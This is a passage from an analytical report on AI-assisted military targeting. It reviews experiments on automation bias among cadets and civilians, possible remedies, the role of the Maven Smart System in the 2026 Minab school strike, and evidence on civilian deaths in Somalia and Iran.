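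*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for practice scores, age and other differences.

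The cadets' military training may have helped, but the study can't prove it, because West Point selects its students and the civilians took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting an adviser more is sensible if it really has been tested, but in this study the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. A misleading description of a real system might sway them too.

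Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they interpret this as a sign of distrust. The figure probably exaggerates the problem. The number of cadet trials, 516, is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

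### When people can't check

Civilians deferred to the machine much more in a simulated drone strike. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) showed participants eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

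The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, 135 people at a university reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the university group and from 65 to 41 percent in the online group. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

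Participants had some reason to reverse their answers. They never found out which answers were right, they were unsure of their own memory, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. They could look at the last image for as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the symbol. A targeting officer who sees a label but can't open the original video is in a similar position.

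At the other extreme, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* found that AI labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to Australian officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets watch videos of a person approaching friendly troops and decide whether to fire. Some videos had boxes and labels like those of a computer vision system, and some of these labels were wrong. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

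The ability to check may explain much of the difference between these results.

| Participants | Could they check the answer? | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| People in the simulated drone strikes | No, the symbol had disappeared | Most disagreements reversed their answer, at random |
| Very experienced radiologists | Yes, but it took difficult judgement | Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% |
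| West Point cadets, easier rounds | Yes, with a guide | Followed about 8% of the time |
| Australian officer cadets | Yes, by watching the video | No detectable effect |

The groups also differed in training, and the Australian researchers had warned their cadets that labels might be wrong. To test whether access to the original images explains the different results, researchers could give the same soldiers the same advice with and without those images.

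### Rejecting good advice

The largest experimental study with military personnel found distrust of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* by the security expert Schneier (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

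Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Willingness to approve a strike is also different from the ability to spot a bad one. If the software is less reliable than the officers, people should trust it less. More detail helps if it lets people see which recommendations are sound, but does harm if it only makes every recommendation more convincing.

Rejecting good advice can kill people too. Maven detected the shepherd in the drone video much faster than the analyst did. An operator who has learned to ignore the software's boxes after hundreds of false alerts could miss the one around a civilian. Automatic cues don't always help even when people use them. In an experiment on detecting undersea threats, people relied on the cues about as much as they should have, but the cues did not help them find or classify more targets during the hours when they were most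 alert (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*).

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two older accidents show that telling people to trust the machine less is not enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification were part of the cause, and that established practice favoured its automated settings. In both cases the system was wrong, and the people and procedures around it did not stop the attack.

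In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The military's investigation described the error a little differently: crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, while the ship's recorded data correctly showed it climbing.

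The Patriot crew might not have shot down the Tornado if they had been more doubtful of the system's identification. The Vincennes crew misread their own system, so a clearer display of altitude changes or more practice under pressure would have helped them more than doubt. Both accidents had several causes, and we can't infer from either how common its kind of error is. But training that covers only automation bias would not prepare crews to avoid misreading a system that is correct.

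### Which remedies work?

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer is one of the best-supported methods for reducing over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that it works. However, one of the successful experiments was about planning healthy meals. People in the simulated drone strikes also answered first, but they reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Judging first mainly helps if reviewers have evidence to base their judgement on and then have to explain any change. It also takes more time, and an analyst can't judge an image independently if a box has already been drawn on it. The military could use this method for strikes near civilians and for a random sample of other cases.

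The evidence for showing people the machine's confidence is weaker. In an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, confidence information did not help people use automated advice more accurately, but information that made the advice more transparent did (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). Some earlier studies found that graded alarms helped people who were doing a second task at the same time. Targeting officers often have several tasks, so confidence scores might still help them, but only if the scores are accurate. The experimental Air Force program's estimates of its own accuracy were far too high, so showing them to officers would have been misleading.

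An AI's explanations can help people or mislead them. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their first analysis, but their 2026 update found that people improved more when the AI explained its answers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the task from scratch. For example, an AI might label a vehicle a launcher because it is long and has a covered load. That explanation sounds convincing but may fit a fuel tanker equally well. A link to the three original images lets the analyst check whether the label is right.

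Warnings that AI can make mistakes are easy to add, but they don't seem to work well. A general warning doesn't show a reviewer which answer to doubt. The robot in the drone experiment gave one, and people followed the robot anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial whose title includes the conclusion that "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". The Australian cadets also received a warning, and may have responded by ignoring all the labels, including the correct ones.

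The results from West Point and the experienced radiologists suggest that longer training is more promising. But neither study assigned people to training at random, and the radiologists' experience was with mammograms more than with AI. Reviewers probably need both kinds of knowledge. They should practise on cases where the machine was wrong and on cases where it was right but they were tempted to overrule it.

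Supervisors could also plant errors in the reviewers' work. Airport X-ray machines do something similar by inserting a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy, probably because they stop expecting mistakes. Planted errors might keep reviewers looking, and would also let supervisors measure how well review works. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70 percent, give or take 13 percentage points. The software must remove every planted target before anyone can act on it. There seems to be little evidence on how well this method works with military AI.

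A second reviewer should help most when starting from scratch. In the earlier example, an independent reviewer misses 10 of the 100 errors. If a second reviewer has the same catch rate and makes unrelated mistakes, only 1 error gets through. But if both see the machine's label first and each accepts 70 percent of its errors, 49 get through, and more if they tend to accept the same ones. Real reviewers' mistakes are seldom unrelated, since a cloud that hides part of a truck hides it from everyone. Direct evidence on second reviewers for AI output seems scarce.

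More time helps people catch mistakes if there is something to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research on aviation, medicine and the military which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have too much to think about. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time or saw less of the aircraft. Rest also matters, because fatigue made people in the undersea experiment more confident in their false alarms, and that confidence gives a tired analyst less reason to ask for another look.

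### From volunteers to a targeting cell

The percentages in these experiments are poor estimates of how often a targeting cell would miss an error. Some differences suggest real staff would do better. They have more training than online volunteers, they know that people may die, and they can ask for another image or call a colleague. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online work sites benefited less from AI than other participants did.

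Other differences suggest that staff would do worse. Advice in several of the experiments was wrong about half the time, but a good military system may be wrong once in 50 cases, so its users have less reason to stay alert. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, while targeting staff may use the same software for months. The Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" was sceptical at first. Commanders can also press staff to work faster, a pressure that a survey on a laptop does not reproduce.

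An LLM's errors can also be hard to spot because only one sentence in a page of text may be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which 77 people used an LLM into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task carefully and accepted false statements even after hesitating. Targeting staff in a hurry could make the same mistakes with an LLM's summary of 30 intelligence reports.

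Most of these experiments also test only whether people accept a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher that the software failed to flag.

The military could get much better estimates by testing its own staff. It could give a targeting cell 200 old files whose correct answers are known, with a wrong label in 10 of them and a missing no-strike site in another 10. Half the staff would see the software's output before judging the files, and the other half would see it afterward. Running the test near the end of a 12-hour shift, with a commander asking for results, would make it more realistic than any published experiment.

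## What part did AI play in the Minab school strike?

The main cause of the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 was probably an intelligence record that had been out of date for years before the war. AI may have contributed less directly, because staff used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to prepare target lists in minutes, and some expected it to warn them about old intelligence. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late November 2026, so most of what we know about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

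### A school on an old naval base

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times reports that Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation published in September. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had also been easy to find online.

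The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as a military target, according to the legal journal Just Security. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Bloomberg report that the *Los Angeles Times* carried in June.

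The analyst had found the error almost seven years before the strike, but the correction was stored where targeting staff would not see it. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, DIA's old MIDB.

### How the building passed review

Central Command took the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to an Associated Press story carried by Montana Sports. The command had reviewed its targets before the war. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

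Specialists can also compare old and new satellite images to find changes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison, and that without one, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

The age of the images does not fully explain why the reviewers missed the school. *The New York Times* reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall was up and the football pitch was visible from above. Perhaps the reviewers' image was too blurred to show the pitch, or perhaps they used it only to confirm the coordinates.

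No civilian harm official reviewed the site either. These officials look for schools, hospitals and homes that a strike might hit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their number across the department by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Erfan writes that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. TribLIVE reports that a Central Command spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person was assigned to the mission but would not give another number.

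### The strike and the death toll

The missiles hit at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to a provincial governor quoted in a *Washington Post* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was a school day. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base, and found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor. Children had gone upstairs by the time the second hit, and it killed many of them.

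Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). If the mission is right, the missile was not aimed at the base next door and sent off course. But the people who chose the target may not have known it was a school, since they would have aimed at the same spot if they believed it was a naval building.

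There is no final count of the dead. On 11 March *The Washington Post* reported at least 175 deaths. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165, and Iranian state media gave 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites two later, lower counts. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and another count found 157 dead, including 123 children.

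The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two strikes that day, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It counted 22 in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The lower figures are probably more accurate because the prosecutor broke his down by type of victim, although the groups Shalev lists add up to 155.

### What the Pentagon has admitted

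President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't sure who was responsible, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The inquiry has moved slowly since then, at least in public. In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months,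 while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report. In the statements quoted by Gulf News, they attack the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and do not discuss where the missiles landed. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission's evidence is therefore much stronger on what happened in Minab than on what happened inside Central Command.

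The main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The building was a school long before the war | Satellite images and the school's website |
| American missiles hit it | Video, weapons specialists, the UN mission and Cooper's remark |
| A 2019 note about the site never reached the target database | Unnamed officials |
| Pentagon investigators list heavy reliance on AI among the causes | Unnamed officials |
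| The target came from an old record, not from an AI detection | Inference from reports about the DIA data |

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI while the investigation continued. Investigators were also looking into whether staff had used AI this way, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Futurism.

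The strongest claim about AI comes from The Decoder, which writes that Anthropic's Claude, the LLM then running in MSS, "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". If so, the school could have been one of them. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. They also thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. They said this within two weeks of the strike, before investigators had finished, and some of them may have wanted to protect the programme. Still, no public evidence connects an LLM to the school, and no one appears to have reported that computer vision labelled it as a military site.

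By September the official explanation had changed somewhat. Sources involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that investigators had named reliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and images. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) report the same findings, but both draw on Bloomberg, so they do not confirm them independently.

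### Did the software warn anyone?

Press reports conflict on whether staff received a warning. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff expected MSS to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but that it did not. Two months earlier, three sources had told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They said that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

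Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from MSS, or they may have concerned the age of a record and not its contents. If half the files on the list carried the same alert about being seven years old, people could dismiss it much more easily than an alert that the building has a playground.

If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a warning and people overrode it to save time. In that case, Central Command could require someone to resolve each alert before a strike. If staff instead relied on a warning that MSS was not designed to give, they made an error of omission, and Central Command would have to add the missing check or teach staff that MSS doesn't have it. Records of what appeared on the reviewers' screens would probably show which explanation is right, and the Pentagon may already have them.

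### Which cause mattered most?

The wrong database record was the most important cause, because a correct one would very probably have prevented this strike. If the 2019 note had reached the target database and someone had acted on it, Central Command would have had no reason to aim at the building. Children might still have been hurt, because the naval base was less than 100 yards away and missiles hit it that morning too. But planners who knew about the school could have attacked the base at night.

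A recent satellite image would probably have prevented the strike as well, but only if someone had examined it. The 2019 analyst noticed the change, but later reviewers apparently missed it, even though their images may have been just as recent. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, blames a lack of skilled people. He said targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

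The effect of the cuts to civilian-protection staff is harder to judge. At 20 minutes per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in just over four eight-hour days, while one person would need about 42. A team of ten could have checked the first day's targets if it had received the list a week early. A quick look at public maps or the school's website might have been enough to identify the school. We don't know whether the team would have received the list in time.

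The team had also not fixed this error before the cuts. A former official told TribLIVE that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped under Hegseth. By then, DIA's record had been wrong for at least five years. The cuts removed a good chance of catching the mistake, so keeping the staff might well have prevented the strike, though a correct record would have been more certain to prevent it.

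Removing MSS alone would probably not have prevented the strike. Staff working by hand would have drawn on the same database and copied the same coordinates. In the mid-2010s, before MSS existed, target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But Bloomberg's sources said that staff used MSS to build and check target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Someone who spends an hour on a list has more opportunity to question why a naval building would have a football pitch. A shorter list compiled by hand might also have left the building out, but the building's priority as a target is not public.

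An extra week would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to vet the target or get a new image. Planners received an order for an extensive assault in the final days of February, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left them much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. But the school was at a fixed site, so staff could have checked it in any week of the previous seven years, and several reviews in that period did not correct the record.

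People left a false record in place. AI probably made it easier to act quickly on that record and many others, and may have made staff feel that something else was checking the record. Asking whether people or AI caused the strike may therefore be misleading.

### How AI can influence a human decision

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a reasonable defence if the company never offered to check for such deficiencies, although it also has a large contract to protect. Software can work as designed and still contribute to an accident if its users overestimate what it does. Former officials quoted by O'Connor said that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

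David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, has said he believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, because American doctrine leaves that decision to a commander. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A company may not be able to see what users ask its model on classified military networks.

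AI can influence a strike even when a human approves it. Suppose a commander receives a list of 200 targets the night before a war. One entry is labeled "naval facility" and shows coordinates, a suggested missile and no warnings. The commander can reject it and is fully responsible for approving it. But software may have helped put the building on the list, rank it, and determine whether the screen showed the age of the record. If the entry had shown "last checked in 2019" in red, the commander might have asked for a new image.

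Even the absence of a warning can influence the decision. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 old target files are wrong. If the software detects 16 of them and raises no false alarms, only 4 of the 984 files without a warning are wrong, or about 0.4 percent. If the software does not look for such errors, 2 percent of the files without a warning are wrong, about five times the rate in the first case. A file without a warning looks the same in both cases, and staff who mistakenly believe the software catches most of these errors may skip a check they would otherwise have made.

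### Changes since the strike

The main known change at Central Command is that it uses AI more widely to check the intelligence behind targets. According to Erfan, Palantir has added functions to MSS that recheck this intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Some targeting experts also want software to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This could have worked in Minab even without the 2019 note, because there was public information about the school.

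The idea is sensible because a computer can compare thousands of coordinates with a public map overnight, which no team of ten could do. Suppose the new functions examine 1,000 files, 10 of which describe a building that has become a school or clinic. If they catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 50 others, staff must check 58 files, which takes about 19 hours at 20 minutes each. That is a small effort to avoid eight such attacks. The two missed files would become more dangerous, though, if staff stopped looking at unflagged files.

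No public evidence shows how well the new checks work. Later strikes are a poor test, because an attack can kill civilians even if the target was correct. In early September 2026, for example, an American bomb hit a wedding in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the bomb had missed its intended target, and it is unclear why. If it malfunctioned, better checks on target records would not have prevented this.

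Central Command could test the functions on old target files for which it now knows the correct answers. It should include many files besides Minab's, because the developers knew about that mistake when they designed the functions. It should also check whether the software can search the tool that held the 2019 note, because AI can't find a correction in a database it can't access.

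## Has AI targeting reduced harm to civilians?

No public evidence shows that AI has made American strikes safer for civilians. In the main before-and-after comparison, from Somalia, there were more deaths after Project Maven's software arrived. But the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there a few months earlier, so the comparison can't establish that the software caused the increase. A single disaster like Minab isn't conclusive either, because software may have prevented other attacks that nobody heard about.

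### The case for and against

A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm in conflicts. Manson said in an interview carried by Techyes that, in her reporting, she found many military users who wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm.

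The software could reduce harm to civilians by detecting people whom analysts miss, like the shepherd in the drone video, by giving analysts more images and reports to help them identify a target, and by showing schools and hospitals on the same map as the targets. There is room for improvement, because people working without AI also make many mistakes. In Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), the journalist Azmat Khan, who has investigated earlier American air wars, names the misidentification of civilians as one of the biggest recurring problems.

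Critics expect AI targeting to bring more strikes and less scrutiny of each. Elke Schwarz, a researcher on AI in warfare, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that these systems put speed and scale first. More strikes could kill more civilians overall even if each strike kills fewer. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year and kills 40 civilians. If software halves the deaths per strike but lets the air force carry out 300 strikes, it will kill 60 civilians a year. Supporters might answer that more strikes end a war sooner, but they would also need evidence for that.

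Software can also repeat an error at every base that uses it. A detector that confuses fuel tankers with launchers will do so everywhere, whereas analysts working separately will often mistake different trucks for launchers. But if somebody notices the problem, engineers can correct the detector for everyone at once.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. The deaths per 100 strikes below are calculated from his totals.

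| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 deaths came from the higher rate per strike.

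The toll per strike is the better test of whether AI makes strikes more discriminating, but the evidence that this toll rose is weak. One in 7 of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in 5 of the later ones is about 31. If the risk to civilians had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

The death counts are uncertain too, because Airwars builds them largely from local reports. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that the United States confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. Shabibi's minimums total 104 for only four of those years, so they probably include some incidents with weaker evidence or ones that Airwars added later. According to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria can attribute other forces' strikes to the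 United States. Such mistakes would distort the comparison mainly if they became more or less common after 2017.

Official figures are a poor substitute. The same Airwars page lists only five deaths confirmed by the United States. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, dismissed Amnesty International's findings on civilian deaths as "incorrect", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. In 2019 the command admitted that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians, whose deaths are the subject of The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*.

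### What else changed in 2017

The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits on strikes there. Shabibi writes that commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

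The timing suggests that the new rules caused the first increase in strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation and 47 in 2018. Both periods averaged just under four strikes a month, although Maven was absent for nearly all of the first. The pace then rose to 12 a month, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to this later rise, but so may the course of the fighting.

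Starting the "before" period in April 2017 would make the comparison fairer, because the loose rules would apply to both periods. Airwars could do this with its existing records. But the result would be very imprecise, because it would rest on only about three dozen strikes before Maven's arrival.

It is also unclear how much the military used the software. Special operations troops in Somalia at first disconnected it, so some strikes in the "after" period may not have involved AI. Even for Iraq and Syria, where Maven arrived in the same month, the number of strikes it supported remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the investigation. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. If commanders were generally less careful there, the results may not apply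 elsewhere.

The strike that killed the mother and daughter took place in April 2018, four months after Maven arrived. The Continent reports that a secret military investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. It is unclear whether the team used Maven. The team's inexperience could have led to the same mistake with or without the software.

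Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also writes that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths and that establishing AI's role across a large sample is "nigh impossible".

Whether Maven helped depends on how many civilians would have died without it. If the looser rules alone would have raised the toll to 70 deaths per 100 strikes, Maven saved lives by keeping it at 52. If they would have raised it only to 45, Maven made strikes more dangerous. The Somalia figures fit both possibilities, but they do count against the strongest claim, that AI protects civilians well enough to outweigh looser rules and a faster pace.

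### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in 2019, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was riding home through the Syrian village of Barisha with two friends after working at an olive press. About 300 metres away, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

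The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

If this account is correct, the detector worked as intended and found a vehicle that people had overlooked. But a box around a vehicle doesn't show whether the men inside are fighters or labourers, and a commander with troops on the ground has little time to find out. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

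The same ability could have protected the shepherd, because noticing a person there would have been a reason to stop the strike, whereas at Barisha it led to one. A detector that misses fewer people will produce more of both outcomes. To estimate the detector's overall effect on civilians, the military would have to count the strikes it stopped as well as those it prompted.

### Civilian deaths in Iran

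The war with Iran involved far more strikes than the campaign in Somalia, but there is no similar war to compare it with. Human Rights Activists in Iran, based in Washington and The Hague, documented 12,798 US and Israeli attacks between 28 February and 8 April 2026. *Between Missiles and Repression*, a summary from its news agency, HRANA, reports at least 3,636 deaths: 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people whose status it couldn't confirm. If all 714 were civilians, the civilian toll would be 2,415.

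These are minimums, because the organisation requires at least two independent sources for each entry. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* (2026), from the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), cites sources whose counts range from 1,030 to 2,362 civilian deaths. NIAC reports that Iran's health ministry gave a total of 3,468 dead for the same 40 days.

The documented toll is about 13 civilian deaths per 100 attacks, a quarter of the later rate in Somalia. This does not mean that AI made strikes four times safer, because many targets in Iran were missile sites, radars and bases, where fewer civilians are likely to be nearby, and the two sets of records count attacks differently. The American figure of more than 13,000 targets alone exceeds the organisation's total for both countries.

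It is also hard to tell which country killed whom. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a brief written with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, says that neither country has systematically reported which strikes it carried out. The two countries use many of the same munitions and probably share intelligence. Investigators can sometimes assign responsibility for a single strike. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission attributed the attacks on the Minab school and a sports facility to the United States.

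Those two attacks killed at least 178 people by the mission's count. If American strikes killed no other civilians, the toll would be about 1.4 deaths per 100 American targets. If they killed all 1,701 documented civilians, it would be about 13. This range is too wide to show whether the American software protects people. Even knowing who carried out every strike would not isolate AI's effect, because both militaries reportedly used AI in targeting. HRANA's summary lists AI use "with minimal human oversight" among its concerns, while the March brief called AI's precise role unclear.

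The pace of strikes may have reduced the time for checking, as the brief argues, but pace alone doesn't explain the deaths. On 9 March, the deadliest day in the brief's data, nearly 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians. That was about a quarter more strikes than on the average day in the longer report, but six times as many civilian deaths. The targets hit that day, and who was near them, probably mattered more than the number of strikes.

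Airwars also found at least 12 strikes between 28 February and 20 March that reportedly killed ten or more civilians, or about one every two days. In eight years of American bombing in Iraq and Syria, it found fewer than 260 such strikes, or about one every 11 days. But bombing was much more intense in Iran, where the United States and Israel claimed to have hit about 4,000 targets in four days. That is more than the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months, according to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*. Each strike in Iran could therefore have been less dangerous to civilians, even though strikes that killed ten or more were more frequent.

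### Records for a fair comparison

The military may not know which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

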